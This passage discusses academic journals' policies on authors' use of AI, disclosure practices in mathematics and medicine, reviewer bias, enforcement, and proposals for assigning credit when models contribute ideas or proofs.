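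The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS) is much stricter. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (October 7, 2026) strongly discourages authors from using AI to generate arguments, proofs or examples, or to summarize other people's work. It also discourages them from using AI to make a paper more readable. The more they use AI in these ways, the more likely an editor is to reject the paper without sending it to referees. Authors may use AI to draw up an early reading list, and perhaps to write code for formal models.

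BJPS requires authors to declare any use of AI immediately after the abstract. For anything more complicated than translation, they must add a full account that includes the tools, dates and exact prompts. BJPS calls its approach precautionary because philosophers have not agreed on the proper use of AI. It also describes philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding as well as truth, a reason that would still apply if models argued better than philosophers.

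PLOS Medicine (2026) explained recent changes to the AI policies of its publisher, PLOS, in an editorial on December 2. PLOS sets one policy for all its journals. According to Manusights' *PLOS ONE's AI Policy*, a guide from a company that checks manuscripts before submission, authors must disclose any use of AI to generate or revise content or support the research. They do so in the methods section, the acknowledgments or a figure legend, and explain how they checked the output. They don't have to disclose help with grammar or clarity. An earlier wording in PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* did not include this exemption. PLOS's stated reason is that articles should report the listed authors' own work and ideas.

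| | *Ethics* (Portmore's guidelines) | BJPS | PLOS Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May a model supply arguments or interpretations? | Yes, if the author cites it | Strongly discouraged | Only with disclosure, and the ideas must be the authors' own |
| May a model edit the language? | Yes, with an acknowledgment | Strongly discouraged | Yes, without disclosure |
| Where does the statement go? | Citations and acknowledgments | After the abstract, with details in an appendix or online | Methods, acknowledgments or figure legend |
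| What must it include? | Which tools, and how the author used them | Tools, dates and exact prompts | Tools, uses, parts affected and how the authors checked the output |

Suppose a researcher writes a commentary arguing that doctors may prescribe placebos if they tell their patients. An AI model suggests the objection that some patients will stop taking drugs that work, and then edits her prose. At *Ethics* she would cite the model for the objection and acknowledge its editing. At *BJPS* both uses would count against her. At *PLOS Medicine* she would have to disclose that the model suggested the objection, but not that it edited her prose.

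She would also have to make sure that the objection was her "own" idea, which is hard to reconcile with disclosing that it came from a model. The sensible reading is that she must have examined the objection and be ready to defend it. But then "own" means only that she endorses the objection, so readers still need the disclosure to know where it came from.

### Finding out who had the idea first

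Portmore sees a problem with his own citation rule. When a model suggests an objection, it has probably learned it from somebody's published work, so an author who cites only ChatGPT may be crediting the wrong source. He compares this to crediting a colleague with an objection that the colleague had heard from John Rawls. Ideally, he says, the author would find and cite the original source, and acknowledge ChatGPT for bringing it to her attention.

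This works well for famous ideas. Suppose a philosopher argues that we should always do whatever produces the most happiness overall, and a model suggests the objection that this view treats separate people as one person, whose losses and gains can cancel out. Rawls made that objection famous in 1971, so any referee would expect a citation.

The remedy also avoids the problem Vassilevska Williams raised, that models don't track their sources. Philosophers normally cite whoever published an argument first, even when they thought of the argument independently, so the author has to search the literature, not the model's training data. The BJPS instruction to look for sources that AI "may have made use of" is harder to follow.

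Obscure sources are a bigger problem. If the model's next objection comes from a little-read doctoral thesis, the author may search for an afternoon, find nothing and cite ChatGPT. The thesis writer then gets no credit, and probably needs it more than a famous philosopher like Rawls does. Asking the model where the objection came from might help, but the author would have to check the answer because models invent references.

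A journal can't reasonably demand more than a serious search, but it could ask the author to state that a model suggested the objection and that she found no earlier source. That statement would be accurate even if she had missed the thesis, and anyone who knew of an earlier version would have a reason to contact her.

Portmore's rule about borrowed wording is less convincing. In the comments at Daily Nous, Brian Weatherson observed that graduate students get a great deal of help from their advisers and thank them only in general terms. Students don't usually put an adviser's rephrasing in quotation marks and cite it. David Wallace said he suggests wording to his students all the time and considers it part of his job. Another commenter replied that when someone suggests a specific objection, a general thank-you is "at best bad form," and the author should credit that person in a footnote.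 So ordinary academic practice supports Portmore on objections but not on small changes of wording.

One commenter thought Portmore was too lenient about replies to objections, because defending the thesis is the author's job. An author who discloses that a model wrote both the objection and the reply is being honest, but she can claim much less credit for the argument.

### What authors disclose

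Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, wanted to know how many of his colleagues disclosed their use of AI. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), he opened every new paper from September 14 to 18, 2026, in two sections of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication. He found 76 papers in each section.

| What the paper said about AI | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Share of all 152 |
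| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 42 | 43 | 56% |
| The authors did not use it | 2 | 4 | 4% |
| They used it only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 5% |
| They used it for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 35% |

Of the 67 papers with a statement, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics. This share, about four in five, can't be generalized to all mathematicians, because those who used AI had more reason to write a statement. If every statement was accurate, the share among all 152 papers was at least 35 percent. It could have been as high as 91 percent if everyone who wrote no statement had also used AI for the mathematics. De Bie thinks 35 percent is probably too low.

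He then emailed every paper's authors, about 300 people in all. He asked for a statement if the paper had none and sometimes suggested improvements if it had one. By the time he published his results, he had received 33 replies, some of them written by AI. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers. Others were willing to disclose that they had used AI but refused to name the model. One reported that AI had found a connection they had never noticed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers.

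The 85 papers without an AI statement are not all cases of concealment. De Bie found that people who hadn't used AI needed some convincing to say so. Research Information's *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors* (2026) reports "widespread uncertainty" among academic authors about what they should disclose. Springer told a journal board on which De Bie serves that it would require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026, so a missing statement should soon be more informative.

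In medicine, disclosure seems to be much rarer than in De Bie's sample. RheumNow, a medical news site, covered new guidance from *JAMA* in 2026 and reported that very few authors disclosed their use of AI, even though that use was growing. It said this was because some authors were unfamiliar with disclosure statements and others feared biased reviews. Clearer instructions would help the first group but not the second.

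### Whether disclosure makes readers suspicious

Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, expects reviewers to become suspicious when they learn that an author used AI. Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, examined 15 policy documents from publishers and AI conferences and found that they rarely tell reviewers how to interpret a disclosure. A reviewer who distrusts AI can therefore mark a paper down for a use the journal permits, and the author may never find out.

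This shows that reviewers have room to be biased, and the *JAMA* report shows that authors are worried about it. Neither measures how often reviewers are biased. A good test would send two groups of reviewers the same manuscript, with an AI statement in only one version, and compare their scores. It should also vary what the statement says, because reviewers might not care that a model corrected the grammar but might reasonably look harder at a proof that a model wrote.

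Journals could reduce the fear even without such a test. According to Manusights, PLOS tells authors that disclosing AI use will not hurt their paper's chances. BJPS authors have good reason to worry, because the journal states in its policy that greater use makes rejection more likely, and its editors see the disclosure. The journal's reason is coherent, since it doesn't want philosophy that a model wrote, but the policy also gives authors who used AI a strong incentive to hide it.

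### The case for detailed statements

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to urgently require detailed statements of AI use. Kretschmer (2026) bases much of the argument in *On AI Disclosures* on reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50 percent more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers Kretschmer had to review were poor and relied heavily on AI.

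Half of those 12 were obviously worthless, but the others were harder to spot. One received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening and didn't notice that the later proofs had no substance. One team admitted that they had never read their own submission. They wanted to see whether a generated paper could get past the referees, and they planned to train their model on the feedback.

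SODA already required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer considers the rule so vague that it was practically useless. The conference rarely disciplined authors who broke it, and few of those who followed it gave enough detail to help. Detail would be valuable because SODA only guarantees that referees will read the first ten pages of a submission. If the authors disclosed that a model had produced the proof on page 23 and that nobody had checked it, a referee would know to read that page.

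Kretschmer's figures come from one reviewer's share of the submissions and depend on his judgment of which papers relied on AI. But even one empty paper with good scores shows that referees can't count on polished writing as a sign of careful work.

Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* (2026) gives a reason why pure mathematicians might not need to disclose AI help. Readers can check a proof whatever its origin, so they don't have to trust the tool. Mathematicians don't footnote the colleague they discussed an idea with over coffee, and disclosure has always been limited to things that affect how a reader should evaluate the result.

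This is true of a proof that somebody has checked, but experts at SODA gave good scores to one they hadn't checked. Readers also judge more than whether a theorem is true. A committee hiring a mathematician wants to know what she can do, and it can't tell from a correct proof whether she found it.

### Burden and enforcement

The most common practical objection is that detailed statements take too much work. Editors who responded to Open Library of Humanities' *AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report* (2026) said that AI tools are now so widespread that authors could not realistically declare every use. In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, Hosseini et al. (2025) argue that disclosure should be optional when a model only helps with the writing.

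An exemption for language editing, like the one at PLOS, removes most of the burden of disclosure, and the rest is small. In his own statement, Kretschmer needs only two sentences to explain that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to look up and check facts, remind him of words and help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself. Mathematicians can also use CTAN's *mathAIdisclose*, an add-on for the typesetting system LaTeX that links each disclosure to a particular lemma or theorem and prints the disclosures as footnotes or at the end of the paper.

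The burden grows if journals ask for the wrong details. Lloyd (2025), in *Epistemic Responsibility*, wants authors to set all AI-generated text in a different typeface or in block quotations. That would work for a paragraph pasted from a chatbot, but not for one that a model drafted and the author rewrote twice. The rule would also not cover the placebo objection if the researcher had put it in her own words.

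Lloyd's proposal to name the person who checked the AI content is more useful, because readers would know whom to ask. But he would let a research assistant do the checking and hold both the assistant and the author responsible. Checking references seldom earns authorship, so the assistant could share the blame for a mistake without being listed as an author.

Reiter and Berinsky (2026), in *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, also ask which tasks the authors gave to AI and who reviewed the output. Their journal, the *American Journal of Political Science*, requires the exact version rather than just "ChatGPT". Knowing the version can help if that model turns out to make a particular mistake, but the task matters much more for deciding credit.

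Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that researchers keep a short record, as they work, of the choices that AI shaped. In the retirement study, the psychologist could have noted that the model chose the statistical method and that she considered no alternative. Without that note, she might sincerely remember six months later that she chose the method herself.

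Enforcement is a harder problem. Turner, who requires AI disclosures from his own students but dislikes such rules, points out that a detector can't reconstruct how an author worked. Someone could ask a model for an argument and then write every sentence without help. Dishonest authors can leave the disclosure box unchecked, so the burden of explaining falls on honest ones. BJPS editors can't use a detector because their policy forbids them to share manuscripts with AI, including the detector Pangram, but PLOS may use detectors in its checks.

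Turner also reports that Harlan Krumholz, editor of the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, has decided not to require AI disclosures. Authors are still responsible for what they publish, and any AI they used to conduct the research should still be reported in the methods section. This policy is closer to Kretschmer's position than it sounds. In mathematics, finding the proof is the research, so the same principle would require an author to disclose a model that found it.

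Journals can't reliably detect gift authors either, yet few people would drop the rule against them. A rule gives a journal grounds to act when the truth comes out, as it did when the SODA authors admitted they hadn't read their own paper. Turner's objection is strongest against a journal that punishes disclosure, because an unenforceable rule there mainly disadvantages honest authors. Kretschmer doesn't claim that disclosure would solve every problem, and it has the best chance of working where authors lose nothing by telling the truth.

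### Subtracting what a machine could do

Even a complete and honest disclosure of AI help doesn't settle how much credit the human author deserves. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes subtracting every part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, "even if a human happened to perform that component manually." The author would keep credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organizing a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics.

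An old puzzle shows how this would work if we imagine that nobody has solved it yet. A mathematician cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. She searches the literature and tries hundreds of arrangements. Then she notices that every domino covers one black square and one white one, but the two missing corners are the same color. That leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover the board. She checks 20 other boards the same way and writes a paper.

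Under Guo's rule, she would keep the credit for asking the question and noticing the colors, but get none for the literature search, the failed arrangements, the 20 extra boards or routine drafting, because a standard model could do all of them. A colleague who had the same two ideas and left everything else to a model would get the same credit.

The best feature of Guo's proposal is that authors gain nothing by hiding a model's routine work, because nobody gets credit for such work. Guo would therefore apply the same standard to every paper and not rely on AI detectors. Guo still wants authors to disclose what AI did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, but would normally leave out the product's name.

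Deciding what a standard tool can reproduce is difficult. A model given the observation about colors will probably produce the remaining boards. If it is given only the original question, it might produce the observation too, in which case the mathematician would keep credit only for the question. If the model produced the observation in three runs out of ten, it is unclear whether her insight would count as reproducible. The answer would also change as models improved, so a hiring committee would have to use the tools that existed when she did the work, or her paper could lose most of its value while she was applying for the job.

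Subtraction is also a poor test of authorship. Standard 8.12 lets psychologists take credit for work they "actually performed," with no exception for work a machine could have done. A model might be able to reproduce everything a research assistant does in a year of coding interviews and running statistical tests, but if the study depended on her work, the paper should still acknowledge it. Guo's rule makes more sense for comparing the originality of papers than for deciding who should be an author.

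It also leaves out the people whose ideas a model used. The part that an evaluator subtracts may belong to someone else, and it still needs a citation. Juhász (2026), in *AI and Mathematics*, separates attribution from complaints about competition, such as some mathematicians' objection that OpenAI began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, after hearing rumors that others were making progress. Using an idea that someone shared in confidence would be a failure of attribution, and Juhász considers it unacceptable.

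He adds that people who have forgotten a conversation can do this without realizing it, much like a model with the conversation in its training data. He also says OpenAI has denied that this happened with Navier–Stokes.

Juhász, a professor at Oxford, judges mathematics mainly by what it adds to public knowledge, whether the discovery comes from people, AI or both. He doesn't see why the public should consider a purely human solution superior to an AI-assisted one. But he thinks people can value a human proof as a human achievement, much as they value handcrafted products. On that view, the mathematician could keep some credit for working out the 20 extra boards by hand, although she would get none under Guo's rule.

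People who pay more for a handmade chair need to know that a factory didn't make it. Similarly, a human proof can have this extra value only if readers can believe that a human found it. Juhász's readers had to consider whether an author had really worked alone, which Guo's evaluators could ignore. Only 6 of the 152 papers in De Bie's sample included that information.
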